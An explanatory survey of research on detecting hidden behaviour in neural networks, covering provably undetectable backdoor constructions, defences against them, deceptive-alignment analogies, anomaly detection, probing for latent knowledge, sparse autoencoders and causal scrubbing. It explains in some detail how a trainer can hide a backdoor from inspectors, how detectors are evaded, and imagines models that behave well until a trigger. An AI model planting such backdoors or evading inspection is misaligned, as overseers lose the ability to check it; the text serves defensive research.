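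An adaptive attack is powerful because the attacker starts after the defender has finished. Inspectors also have this advantage, because they start after the model has been trained. They can run it on any input, alter its parts and design new tools for it while its weights stay fixed. They could still overlook one disguised circuit in a large network, and formal results on undetectable backdoors show that access to the weights isn't always enough to find a backdoor.

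Christiano gave another reason for hope in 2018, though he called the argument extremely subtle. An adversarial example exploits a mistake, but an AI that deliberately causes harm has to use its intelligence to do so. Gradient descent develops intelligence only in parts of the network that do something during training, so inspectors might be able to see those parts operating on the training data.

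Defences that inspect a network's internal activity can still be beaten. One of the detectors that Carlini and Wagner beat examined the last hidden layer, where altered pictures were expected to look unusual. On colour photographs, the altered picture looked more typical than the original 80% of the time, even though the attack hadn't been aimed at the detector. Combining detectors may not help much either. *Adversarial Example Defenses* (2017) reports that combinations of weak defences were not much stronger than their individual parts against an attacker who adapted to them. ARC's emergency plan, which is to train many reporters and heed any alarm, is therefore less safe if the model is trying to evade the reporters. To find out how well a tool copes with concealment, researchers need to have people who understand the tool try to hide something from it.

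## Formal results on inspecting neural networks

In some cases, someone who plants a backdoor in a neural network can prove that nobody will find it. A backdoor is a hidden mechanism that lets anyone with a secret key change the model's output by making a small change to the input. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The company could keep a key and sell customers advice on how to alter the last digits of the amount they request so that the bank always approves the loan.

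### Backdoors that no efficient inspector can find

The theorems cover efficient inspectors, meaning that the time they take grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. Each theorem also assumes that no efficient algorithm can do a certain computation:

| What the inspector can see | Models covered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The model's answers to any inputs they choose, but not its weights | Any classifier | One-way functions exist (functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse) |
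| The weights, the design and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine features | Certain problems about lattices are hard, even for quantum computers |
| The weights, the design and the training data | Networks with one hidden layer of random ordinary neurons | Sparse PCA is hard (finding a faint pattern in a few of many noisy variables) |

For an inspector who can't see the weights, the trainer uses a digital signature. The holder of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone can check the signature, but nobody else can forge one. The trainer adds a signature checker to an ordinary classifier $h$. The new classifier reads part of each input as a message $w$, one bit as the desired answer $y$, and another part as a signature $\sigma$:

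$\tilde{h}(w, y, \sigma) = (-1)^y$ if $\sigma$ is a valid signature of $(w, y)$, and $h(w, y, \sigma)$ otherwise.

Even with the model's weights, an inspector would have to forge a signature to find an input that activates the backdoor and makes the model misbehave, although they might notice the signature checker.

It is harder to hide the mechanism itself from someone who can read the weights. Goldwasser and colleagues managed it for a training method that picks the first layer of weights at random and trains only the last layer. The classifier's answer is the sign of

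$\sum_i w_i \cos(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i))$

where the $g_i$ and $b_i$ are random and the $w_i$ come from training. A dishonest trainer picks a secret vector $k$ and draws the $g_i$ so that each product $g_i \cdot k$ is very close to half of an odd number, such as 1/2 or 3/2. Adding $k$ to an input then shifts every angle by an odd multiple of $\pi$, which reverses the sign of the cosine:

$\cos(2\pi(g_i \cdot (x + k) + b_i)) \approx -\cos(2\pi(g_i \cdot x + b_i))$

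All the terms change sign, so the answer flips too unless their sum was close to zero. To an inspector without $k$, the weights look like ordinary random numbers. An inspector who could tell the difference could also solve hard problems about short vectors in lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions.

Two results from late 2026 bear on whether these assumptions still hold. Anthropic published a much faster quantum attack on some problems about structured lattices. The backdoor proof relies on lattices in general, and the Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) reports that Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured ones. OpenAI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the conjecture that a standard logic problem called 3-SAT takes exponential time. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential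 Time Refutation* (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly $2^{O(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n})}$ for $n$ variables. This is far slower than polynomial time, and the backdoor theorems need only assume that no polynomial-time algorithm exists.

Further training may not remove a backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a trainer can rebuild any network so that gradient descent never changes it. The rebuilt network contains three copies of the original and takes a majority vote of their outputs. Changing a single weight affects at most one copy and never the vote, so every gradient is zero. Goldwasser and colleagues left open whether a backdoor could both survive further training in this way and stay hidden from someone reading the weights. Adding random noise to the input, as Cohen and colleagues did, can neutralise an undetected backdoor if the change that activates it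 is small compared with the noise.

These theorems rule out any general method of certifying a model from an untrusted trainer by reading its weights. They apply much less to developers who inspect their own models. The hidden cosine backdoor requires rigged random numbers, so developers who generate their own are safe from it. Modern training also updates every layer, a case the proof doesn't cover. And the theorems concern what a malicious trainer could build, which is little evidence of what gradient descent would produce by itself.

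### When a defender can win

ARC gave the defender an easier task. In the game that Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, defined, the defender doesn't have to judge a whole model. They get one input and have to decide whether it activates a backdoor:

1. The attacker chooses a range of possible inputs and an ordinary function $f$.
2. A random draw from those inputs picks the trigger, $x^*$.
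3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function $f^*$, which disagrees with $f$ on the trigger but on no more than a share $\varepsilon$ of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either $f$ and a random input, or $f^*$ and the trigger, and has to say which.

The random draw is essential. If attackers could choose the trigger themselves, they could make the two cases look the same.

A defender with unlimited computing power can detect a rare backdoor by training a new function on a small sample of the suspect function's answers. The backdoor probably won't affect the sample, so the new function should give the normal answer to the suspicious input. The defender repeats this many times and flags the input if the suspect function's answer differs from the majority answer. The chance of failure is $d\varepsilon$ up to a constant factor, where $d$ (the VC dimension) measures how flexible the class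 of functions is and $\varepsilon$ is the fraction of answers the backdoor changes. If $d$ is 1,000 and the backdoor changes one answer in a million, $d\varepsilon$ is 0.001.

Real defenders have limited time, but they can still win if an efficient algorithm can learn the class of functions from examples. However, Christiano and colleagues proved that no efficient defender does noticeably better than guessing against general circuits, which neural networks can imitate. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that attackers can use indistinguishability obfuscation, which scrambles a program so thoroughly that nobody can efficiently tell which of two equivalent programs it came from.

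The most encouraging result for interpretability concerns decision trees. A decision tree asks about one bit of the input at a time until it reaches a leaf, which gives the answer. A random input reaches a particular leaf at depth $k$ with probability $2^{-k}$. In a tree with $s$ leaves, the chance of ending up deeper than $k$ is therefore at most $s \times 2^{-k}$. For 1,000 leaves and a depth of 30, this is

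$1000 / 2^{30} \approx 0.000001$

In a decision tree, a backdoor that changes very few answers has to be at the end of a long path. The defender can therefore flag a suspicious input if it goes unusually deep into the tree. This check requires running the tree only once, which takes far less computation than learning the function. ARC calls such a defence mechanistic because it uses the way the function computes its answer. The example is small, but it shows that examining a mechanism can work better than studying behaviour.

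Thomas Read found an example of why the same trick may not work on more complicated functions. He wrote a logical formula that differs from an ordinary one on a single input. On random inputs, every part of his formula receives every combination of values at least one time in eight, so an inspector looking for rarely active parts would find nothing. Rewriting the formula in an equivalent form reveals a part that is almost never active, but the inspector would have to know which rewriting to try.

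ARC studied backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment, in which the trigger stands for an input that makes the model stop cooperating. Christiano and colleagues acknowledged that the analogy is imperfect, since nobody picks a deceptive model's trigger at random and a defence that trains new functions could reproduce the deception. They thought ordinary training was unlikely to perform cryptographic obfuscation, though it could easily produce a network that is hard to read without being cryptographically obfuscated. However, real developers have the training data and can watch all of training, which might be enough to find the trigger.

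How a backdoor gets into a model also matters. Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, considered attackers who can influence a model only through the labels on its training examples. If training installs the backdoor, the model must have learned the rule for triggering it from those labels. A defender with the same number of labelled examples could run the same training and learn the rule too. A rule that is too hard to learn can't get into the model. In tests on four language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, the attacker and the defender both succeeded when the rule was easy to learn, and both did no better than chance when it was cryptographically hard.

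This makes it less likely that an attacker who can only supply bad data could hide something as securely as the attackers in the other proofs. But Kaneko's defender already has examples of the trigger, whereas developers who fear that a model is deceptive have none, and finding one would solve much of their problem.

### Hubinger's two proposals

In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (2019), Hubinger proposed a way to train a model so that it never behaves disastrously, based on Christiano's idea of acceptable behaviour. "Acceptable" should be defined so that people can be happy with any model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average, and so that always behaving acceptably doesn't make the model's task much harder. Acceptable behaviour is a much weaker requirement than perfection because it allows ordinary mistakes.

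Ordinary adversarial training needs an actual input on which the model fails. Hubinger relaxed this by letting the adversary merely describe a kind of input. For the model that waits for the factors of RSA-2048, the description could be "the input contains the factors", and nobody would have to find them. The procedure goes roughly as follows:

1. Developers train the model on its ordinary task.
2. An adversary that can examine the model's internals looks for a description $\alpha$ that makes this product as large as possible:

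   $P(\alpha) \times P(\text{unacceptable behaviour} \mid \alpha)$

3. Developers train the model to make the product smaller.
4. They repeat this until the adversary can't find a description with a worrying score.

The penalty in Hubinger's proposal has two factors, the chance that an input fitting a given description will come up in use and the chance that the model would then behave unacceptably. Estimating the second without running the model on such an input takes a deep understanding of the model. Hubinger wanted to be able to separate a model's picture of the world from its goal and from the process it uses to search for plans. Without tools for this, nobody could calculate the penalty. The proposal also carries the usual risk of training a model against a detector, which is that the model may learn to evade it.

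Hubinger's tech tree from June 2022 sets out how good interpretability tools would have to be, in eight levels. At the lowest level, a tool only has to reveal something about how some trained models work, as the Circuits team did with curve detectors. A worst-case tool has to cover the whole model, so if it finds no dangerous goal, there isn't one. Tools at some other levels have to explain how a model changes as it learns, which might let developers notice a bad goal before the model can hide it. At the top level, tools must also work on deceptive models and keep working when models are trained against them.

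Each level generally builds on the ones below. Hubinger wrote that he could imagine feeling good about humanity's chances only if people had powerful tools for seeing what models are doing during training. The tree doesn't explain how to build these tools. ARC's obfuscation theorem makes the worst-case levels look unachievable for arbitrary finished networks, which is a good reason to put more hope in inspecting models during training.

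### Shorter proofs from better understanding

ARC described its research around this time as an attempt to combine mechanistic interpretability with formal verification (proving that a program behaves as intended). In 2024, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues tested a direct version of this idea in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind modern language models, to pick the largest number from a short list. They then tried 102 ways of proving that a network had at least a certain accuracy.

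The most obvious proof is to run the network on every possible list. It gives the exact accuracy but quickly becomes impractical. With four numbers that can each take 64 values, there are already

$64^4 = 16{,}777{,}216$

lists. A shorter proof has to replace most of these checks with facts about how the network works, such as that it pays most attention to the largest number and copies it to the output. Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs seemed both to require and to provide more understanding of the network. Explanations that were more faithful to the network also gave tighter guarantees. This offers a way to score an interpretation that doesn't depend on whether it sounds convincing: how much does it shorten the proof, and how much accuracy can the proof still guarantee?

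The main difficulty was the part of the network that the explanation left out. A proof must assume that all these leftovers combine in the worst possible way, and the errors compound from one step of the computation to the next. Suppose there are 100 leftover terms, each equal to either 0.1 or −0.1. Their total could be as large as 10. If their signs are independent, it will typically be about

$\sqrt{100} \times 0.1 = 1$

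A proof that has to allow for 10 may guarantee almost nothing, even if the network works very well. The networks were tiny and their task was simple to understand, so the approach is far from a proof about a large language model.

### Heuristic arguments and anomalies

ARC had already decided to give up the certainty of proof. Mathematicians often reason informally by treating two quantities as unrelated until they find a reason to connect them, and then correcting their estimate. Christiano, Neyman and Xu's *Formalizing the presumption of independence* (November 2022) tried to make this reasoning precise. ARC calls such an explanation a heuristic argument. It does not guarantee its conclusion, which a later argument can change.

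Two neurons are enough to illustrate this. Suppose that a network receives three independent random numbers, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each from a bell curve centred on zero. Neuron A is active when $x_1 + x_2 > 0$, and neuron B when $x_1 + x_3 > 0$. Each neuron is active half the time, so if they were independent, both would be active together

$0.5 \times 0.5 = 25\%$

of the time. But the weights show that both neurons use $x_1$. This gives their totals a correlation of $\rho = 1/2$, and the standard formula for two correlated bell curves adds a correction:

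$\frac{1}{4} + \frac{\arcsin(1/2)}{2\pi} = \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{12} = \frac{1}{3}$

The corrected estimate uses only the weights and the assumed inputs, and doesn't require running the network. It is exact in this case, but nobody could track every connection in a large network, so a good heuristic argument would account for the important ones and treat the rest as independent.

Christiano suggested using such explanations for ELK in another text that month, *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In the SmartVault example, developers would first explain why the predictor expects the camera to show a diamond in ordinary cases, which is because there is a diamond in the room. They would then check whether the same explanation accounts for the prediction for each new plan. If the camera would show a diamond because a robber had put up a screen, the prediction would look normal but the reason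 for it would be new, so the developers would reject the plan.

This idea is attractive because people would only have to notice that something had changed, without finding the model's concept of a diamond or translating it into human terms. But a harmless plan might also work for a new reason, so the method needs some way to tell which differences matter.

Progress on mechanistic anomaly detection has been slow. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026), a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), who wasn't speaking for the whole organisation, wrote that nobody had yet turned it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that it was "mostly on the back burner". The researcher couldn't begin to explain how it would work and suspected that nobody else at ARC could either, although many colleagues were still optimistic.

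### Estimates from weights compared with sampling

ARC's recent work focuses on the narrower problem of estimating how often a model would do something terrible. Testing can't measure this if the failure is very rare. Hilton (2025), in *Low probability estimation*, pointed out that such failures can become much more common when conditions change. For example, a deceptive model might behave well until its input indicates that the year is 2032.

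The Alignment Research Center (ARC) first tried this on real but small transformers in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, which compares ways of estimating how often a model's top choice of next word is one that it almost never chooses. Activation extrapolation uses the network's internal activity on ordinary inputs to estimate how likely more extreme activity would be. Importance sampling looks for inputs that make the rare output more likely, then corrects the estimate for having favoured them. Both were better than random sampling, and importance sampling did best. This was a mixed result for ARC because importance sampling depends on finding inputs that make the rare behaviour more likely, so it would be of little use against a model whose rare behaviour is triggered only by something nobody can produce.

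In 2025, as the Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* explains, ARC reorganised its research around doing better than random sampling. The new methods had to be mechanistic, which ARC explains as never assuming that behaviour nobody has seen resembles behaviour they have seen. The 2026 review illustrates this with whole numbers. Score a number +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number, and estimate the average score of all numbers up to $2^{30}$, or about a billion. Suppose that someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 with a score of +1 and 480 with −1. Ordinary sampling gives an average of

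$40 / 1000 = 0.04$

A mechanistic estimate starts at zero, because there is no known reason for either score to be more common, and counts only the numbers that have been checked:

$40 / 2^{30} \approx 0.00000004$

A hidden pattern could make the mechanistic estimate badly wrong. ARC is betting that any such pattern has an explanation, which people could find and add to the estimate. For an AI, this means 1,000 good answers are no evidence about the next one unless something in the model's workings connects them.

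ARC's central conjecture, which it calls the matching sampling principle, is that for any network design, some mechanistic method can estimate the output at least as well as sampling does, on average over random networks of that design. This average-case claim is clearly weaker than requiring a method to work whatever a model's internal structure. ARC hopes to make up the difference by describing each trained network as a typical member of some more structured family.

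The best result so far appeared in 2026, in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*. (An MLP is a plain network of layers of neurons.) The task was to estimate a network's average output over random inputs. Sampling needs about $1/\varepsilon^2$ runs to get an error of about $\varepsilon$, so an error of 0.01 takes 10,000 runs. If each layer has $n$ neurons, a run takes roughly $n^2$ operations. The total time then compares with ARC's method as

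$\frac{n^2}{\varepsilon^2}$ for sampling and $\frac{n}{\varepsilon^2}$ for ARC's method.

ARC's method works like the two-neuron example on a larger scale. It starts with the distribution of the inputs and uses the weights to calculate how each layer changes the averages, correlations and some more complicated relationships. ARC introduced the basic algorithm in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, but found the details that made it accurate only after it began trying to outperform sampling.

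In networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, ARC's methods beat sampling over a very wide range of computing budgets, sometimes with less than a hundredth of the operations. They did even better on rare events. A million samples give almost no information about an event that happens once in 100 million runs, but with a similar amount of computation, ARC's method sometimes estimated probabilities of that size to within 30%. The method often took longer to run than sampling because ARC hadn't optimised it for hardware, and it works less well on deeper networks.

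The networks were also untrained. Their weights were random, and the method ignores the kind of structure that training creates. The result shows that reading a network's weights can work better than running it, even for rare events, but it isn't yet evidence about deception. ARC has since offered more than $150,000 in prizes for better methods of this kind, according to the blogger jamesrahenry.

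For trained models, ARC wants to monitor training, record each piece of structure as it appears, and use that record to correct the estimate. Developers would then estimate the chance of a catastrophe and train the model to reduce it. The plan is consistent with ARC's own theorem, because if a finished network could be obfuscated beyond anyone's ability to read it, someone has to observe its structure as it forms. ARC would also need a mathematical definition of good behaviour, which it called the most neglected part of the agenda in its 2026 review. ARC didn't yet fully understand a single non-trivial example of finding and describing structure, and it wrote that continued failure to find good examples in simple models "will be a huge red flag".

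## Experiments on whether networks use concepts people can read

ARC's worry about ontology is based on imagined networks in which nothing simple corresponds to "the diamond is in the room". Researchers can check whether real networks are like that. The simplest tool is a linear probe, a small classifier that learns to read one property from a network's activations while the network's weights stay fixed. If the probe succeeds, the network represents the property in a fairly simple form, but if it fails, the property may be missing or represented in a more complicated way.

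### Looking for truth without labels

A year after the ELK report, Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to find out what language models take to be true without using any correct answers. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), turns each question into a pair of texts, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It records the model's activations for both and subtracts the average for each ending, so that the probe can't simply read whether the text ends in "yes". The probe then gives each text a probability of being true. If $x^+$ is the "yes" text and $x^-$ the "no" text, training minimises

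$L = [p(x^+) - (1 - p(x^-))]^2 + \min\{p(x^+), p(x^-)\}^2$

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its opposite. A probe that outputs 0.5 for everything would also make the first term zero, but its second term would be 0.25. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the second term is 0.01.

CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy across ten sets of questions and five models, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly. (Burns and colleagues left a sixth model out of the average because it had been trained on most of the test questions.) A probe trained on the correct answers reached 83.7%, so CCS missed much of the information available in the models.

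They also tried to mislead the models by starting the prompt with a series of wrong answers. This made a large difference to only one model, whose accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS stayed above 82%. This gap may mean that the model still represented the correct answers internally when it gave wrong ones. However, starting the prompt with correct answers had a similar effect, so the model's accuracy may have fallen just because the prompt was unusual.

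Burns and colleagues contrasted their work with ARC's. They treated ELK as an empirical problem on which people could make progress with current models. But their main result can't distinguish ARC's direct translator, which reports what the model knows, from its human simulator, which reports what people believe. People knew the answers to all the test questions, so both would have scored equally well.

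Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, showed that the formula has little to do with knowledge. Take any rule $h$ that sorts questions into two groups, labelled 0 and 1, such as whether a question has an even number of letters. A probe with $p(x^+) = h$ and $p(x^-) = 1 - h$ has a loss of

$[h - (1 - (1 - h))]^2 + \min\{h, 1 - h\}^2 = 0$

This is the lowest possible loss, whatever the rule. The proof doesn't show that training would find such a probe, or that a linear probe could compute every rule, so Farquhar and colleagues tested what the method finds in practice.

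In one experiment, researchers asked Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, whether film reviews were positive, and added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of each prompt. Probes trained on the model's internal activations classified the reviews with only 50% accuracy, no better than chance, and many had learned to tell "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the prompt included the opinion of an expert called Alice, and the probes learned Alice's opinion instead of whether the review was positive.

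In another test, Alice sorted texts by topic but always gave the wrong answer about companies because she disliked capitalism. Alice gave no answer for the final text, so the probe could not just copy one from the prompt. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, gave Alice's wrong answer about companies but did well on other topics. Simpler unsupervised methods mostly still gave the right answer.

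A probe that outputs what Alice would say closely resembles a human simulator. The test with film reviews is weaker evidence than it seems because, as Farquhar and colleagues pointed out, the probe may only have detected whether the word "positive" or "negative" appeared twice. The test with companies is closer to ARC's case, but it misled only about half of the probes. It also involved one character with one strange habit, while ARC's simulator would have to reproduce how people interpret evidence in general.

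*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) proposes grouping similar examples and adjusting the activations within each group. This could remove a distraction like "Banana", but it doesn't distinguish a model's own beliefs from those it attributes to someone else. Farquhar and colleagues expected this problem to persist, since a model that predicts internet text benefits from representing what many different people believe. Probes trained on correct labels worked well in all their experiments, but nobody will have such labels for questions that only the AI can answer.

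### Models that know better than they answer

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) built models whose answers differ from their latent knowledge. They trained each model to answer correctly when the name Alice appeared in the prompt and to make a systematic mistake when the name was Bob. In the addition task, for example, a model prompted with Bob's name accepts a sum only if its first digit is one too high, so for 23 + 41 it accepts 74 and rejects 64. They trained 96 quirky models, one for each combination of eight base models and twelve tasks.

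In the crucial test, which had the same structure as ARC's problem, the researchers trained probes only on Alice's easiest questions and then applied them to Bob's hardest ones. During training, the model's upcoming answer matched the correct answer, so a probe could have learned to detect either.

They scored the probes by the chance that a randomly chosen true statement gets a higher score than a false one. A probe that learned Bob's labels scored 0.53 on his hard questions, and one that learned the truth scored 0.87 on Alice's. The best probe trained on easy questions scored 0.79 on Bob's hard ones. The share of the gap it recovered was therefore

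$\frac{0.79 - 0.53}{0.87 - 0.53} \approx 0.76$

or 75% before rounding. When the questions weren't harder than the ones in training, the best probe recovered 89%. CCS recovered only 54% on the hard questions, and 15% when it trained on all the data instead of the easy cases. So its supposed advantage, that it can learn from questions nobody can answer, actually hurt it.

Probes on the middle layers usually gave the true answer, while some on later layers gave the model's false answer. Mallen and colleagues therefore chose the earliest layer that was nearly as informative as the best one, which they could do without using any of Bob's answers.

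They also tried a simple form of the mechanistic anomaly detection that ARC had proposed. They recorded how the probes at every layer normally responded to Alice's easy questions, then measured how unusual each new response was. The best detectors gave one of Bob's hard questions a higher score than one of Alice's about 95% of the time. The method needed no examples of false answers. However, it used statistics about the activations instead of an explanation of why the model answered as it did, and ARC has found it hard to define what such an explanation is.

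Mallen and colleagues' experiment is the closest of these to ARC's choice between reporters, and it mostly produced the honest one. This is good evidence that language models don't have to represent truth in the tangled way ARC feared. But Bob's mistakes follow simple rules that brief training added to models that could already answer correctly, and a human simulator would copy a far richer set of mistakes. The "hard" questions were also only relatively hard, because the researchers had to know the answers to mark them.

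### Sparse autoencoders and the activity they miss

A probe finds only what somebody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder is supposed to find a network's concepts without a list from the researchers. It learns a large dictionary of directions, $d_i$, and rewrites each set of activations, $h$, as a sum of a few of them:

$h \approx b + \sum_i f_i d_i$

Here $b$ is a constant, and $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is present. A common version minimises

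$\|h - \hat{h}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i |f_i|$

where $\hat{h}$ is the rewritten version. The second term pushes most of the $f_i$ to zero. This is meant to undo superposition, so that cars and dogs, for example, get a feature each instead of sharing neurons.

The method works on large models, at least in part. Anthropic reported in 2024 that it had found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet. One responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in both text and pictures, and others responded to abstract things such as mistakes in computer code. *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024) describes autoencoders that OpenAI trained on GPT-4's activations from five-sixths of the way through the network. When OpenAI replaced those activations with the autoencoder's version, GPT-4 predicted text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the computation. The features therefore captured much of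 the information GPT-4 uses to predict text, but they missed enough to make its predictions worse.

Bigger dictionaries help, but perhaps not enough. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) notes that the error in OpenAI's results fits a curve of the form

$E(n) = E_0 + c\,n^{-\alpha}$

where $n$ is the number of features and $E_0$ is a part of the error that doesn't shrink. Suppose that $E_0$ is 0.10 and the rest starts at 0.20 and halves with every tenfold increase in features. The total error falls from 0.30 to 0.20 and then to 0.15, but no dictionary gets it below 0.10. The paper divides the missing activity into features that a larger dictionary would include and errors that would remain. A better procedure for choosing features at the time of use reduced the total but made only a slight difference to the "nonlinear" error, the part that no linear function of the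 activations predicts.

Some of the gap seems to come from using one autoencoder for all kinds of text. *Resurrecting the Salmon* (2025) reports that autoencoders trained on text from a narrow domain explained about 15–20% more of the variation in two of Google's Gemma models than Google's general-purpose autoencoders did. So part of what the general-purpose autoencoders miss is readable. But a developer looking for hidden cognition wouldn't know which domain to train on.

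The share of activity that an autoencoder explains is also an imperfect guide to safety, because the small unexplained part could contain what a developer most needs to know.

In 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team tried sparse autoencoders on a practical task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests. Classifiers built on the autoencoders' features did worse than simple linear probes on the original activations. This was a serious setback for the tool, but not evidence that the network's concepts were alien. The probes' success showed that the network represented harmful intent in a form people could read, and the autoencoders had failed to preserve all of it. However, the probes needed examples of harmful requests, and autoencoders were attractive partly because they might reveal problems for which nobody has examples.

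### Turning activity into text

Even when a feature is good, someone has to work out what it means. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) says of earlier tools that "they don't speak for themselves". Several newer methods have a language model do the interpreting.

*Activation Oracles* (2025) describes a model that answers questions in plain language about another model's activations. Researchers train a copy of the model they want to study, inserting activations into its prompt where words would normally go. The training questions have known answers, such as what a hidden instruction said or which words came next. Researchers then test the copy on quite different problems, such as recovering facts that a model learned in later training.

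This is close to ARC's baseline proposal of training a reporter on questions people can answer. The model may also be using a concept that the oracle doesn't mention, a weakness that ARC would recognise. *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read* (2026) distinguishes between information that is present in the activations and information that the oracle can put into words, and finds that further training can give an oracle blind spots for particular concepts.

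Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replaced known answers with a different check. One copy of the model turns activations $h$ into a short English text $z$, and another tries to recover the activations from the text alone. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) explains that the pair first learns from explanations written by another language model. Further training then reduces the average of

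$\|h - R(z)\|^2$

where $R(z)$ is the second copy's reconstruction. If the text leaves out something important, the reconstruction should get worse. AI agents that used these descriptions did better than agents without them at auditing a deliberately misaligned model, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found.

The check doesn't guarantee that the explanations are true, however. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) notes that they include false claims about what the model has just read, and that these don't become less frequent as training continues. Anyone can easily catch such mistakes by looking at the input, but nobody can check claims about the model's plans that way.

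*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) makes the related criticism that a description might help to identify a set of activations without explaining what they do. For example, "a tenant is complaining about a broken boiler" might narrow down the activations enough for a good reconstruction, yet leave out that the model is deciding whether to lie to the tenant.

The initial explanations also matter, because the language model that writes them can only guess what another model is likely to be thinking, and its guesses will sound reasonable to people. Training on reconstruction moves the text closer to what is in the activations, whereas a human simulator would have no such incentive to match them. But some false claims survive this training, which suggests that it isn't strong enough to remove everything that merely sounds right.

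### Testing an explanation by swapping activity

People can also be too easily satisfied with their own explanations. Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues at Redwood Research observed that researchers had done little to measure how well an interpretation explains a network's behaviour. They published a test for this in December 2022, in *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*.

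Causal scrubbing turns an explanation into a prediction about which activations researchers can swap without changing the result. Suppose the explanation is that a car neuron responds only to windows above wheels. Researchers can then replace the wheel detector's activation with its activation on another picture that has wheels in the same place, and replace the activations that supposedly don't matter with those from any picture. The car neuron should behave as before. If it doesn't, the explanation is incomplete or contains a mistake.

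One way to score the outcome is to ask how much of the network's performance survives:

$\frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{swapped}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{original}}}$

Each $L$ measures error. If the network's error is normally 1, rises to 2 after the swaps, and would be 5 for random answers, the explanation accounts for 75% of the performance.

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* applies the test to one of the field's best-known explanations, that of induction. If "Harry Potter" has appeared in a text and "Harry" appears again, a language model can predict "Potter" by finding the earlier example and copying what followed. The accepted explanation is that one part of the network marks each word with the word before it, and a later part uses these marks to find the right place to copy from. Redwood's test of a small language model led to a more refined explanation. The accepted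 one was a useful simplification, but it was incomplete even for a model far smaller than those that companies were releasing.

Testing an explanation by swapping parts of the network partly addresses ARC's warning that people can "make up" the structure they are looking for. An invented explanation that reaches the right answers by a different method from the network's will probably fail the test. But a high score isn't enough, because researchers who say that everything in the network matters can't swap anything, so their explanation keeps 100% of the performance and explains nothing. Researchers still have to weigh an explanation's score against how specific it is.

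### Chess beyond human strength

Language models learn from human writing, so it would be surprising if they didn't pick up human concepts. AlphaZero is a harder test because it learned chess entirely by playing against itself and became stronger than any human.

McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, trained probes to find human chess concepts in AlphaZero's network. They took some concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program with a hand-designed evaluation, and defined 116 more themselves. These ranged from whether a player has both bishops to whether the opponent threatens checkmate. They repeated the search at every layer and at many points in training.

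McGrath and colleagues found many of the concepts in AlphaZero's network. Probes predicted Stockfish's overall score for a position with an accuracy above 0.75, where 0 is no better than always guessing the average and 1 is perfect. They did much worse when they used the raw board or an untrained network, so AlphaZero's training had made the information easier to read. Some of the largest errors came in twelve positions where the probe's score favoured White much more than Stockfish's did. White could take Black's queen in all twelve, so AlphaZero had apparently begun to take account of the next move.

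The match was incomplete and didn't always improve as AlphaZero got stronger. Probes became better at predicting Stockfish's score for threats as AlphaZero learned, then worse as it improved further. Stockfish's score for material, the value of the pieces on the board, also became harder to read from the later layers. This fits Olah's guess that concepts would become clearer up to about human level and then more alien. The support is weak, though, because AlphaZero may simply have outgrown Stockfish's formulas, and people can think about threats in other ways.

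Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, found a similar pattern within a single network. In a transformer that plays at grandmaster level, probes could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in early layers, but only 50–65% in deeper ones. The researchers described the deeper layers as drifting towards alien representations. Accuracy may instead fall because the deeper layers are selecting a move and no longer have to represent these concepts.

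All these probes looked for ideas that people already had. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, looked for ideas that people lacked. They compared the activations along a line of play that AlphaZero preferred, $z_t^+$, with those along a worse one, $z_t^-$, and searched for the simplest direction $v$ that separated them:

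minimise $\|v\|_1$ subject to $v \cdot z_t^+ \geq v \cdot z_t^-$ at every step $t$.

The researchers kept a direction only if it carried information found in AlphaZero's games but not in human ones, and if examples of it helped another AI learn to play similar positions.

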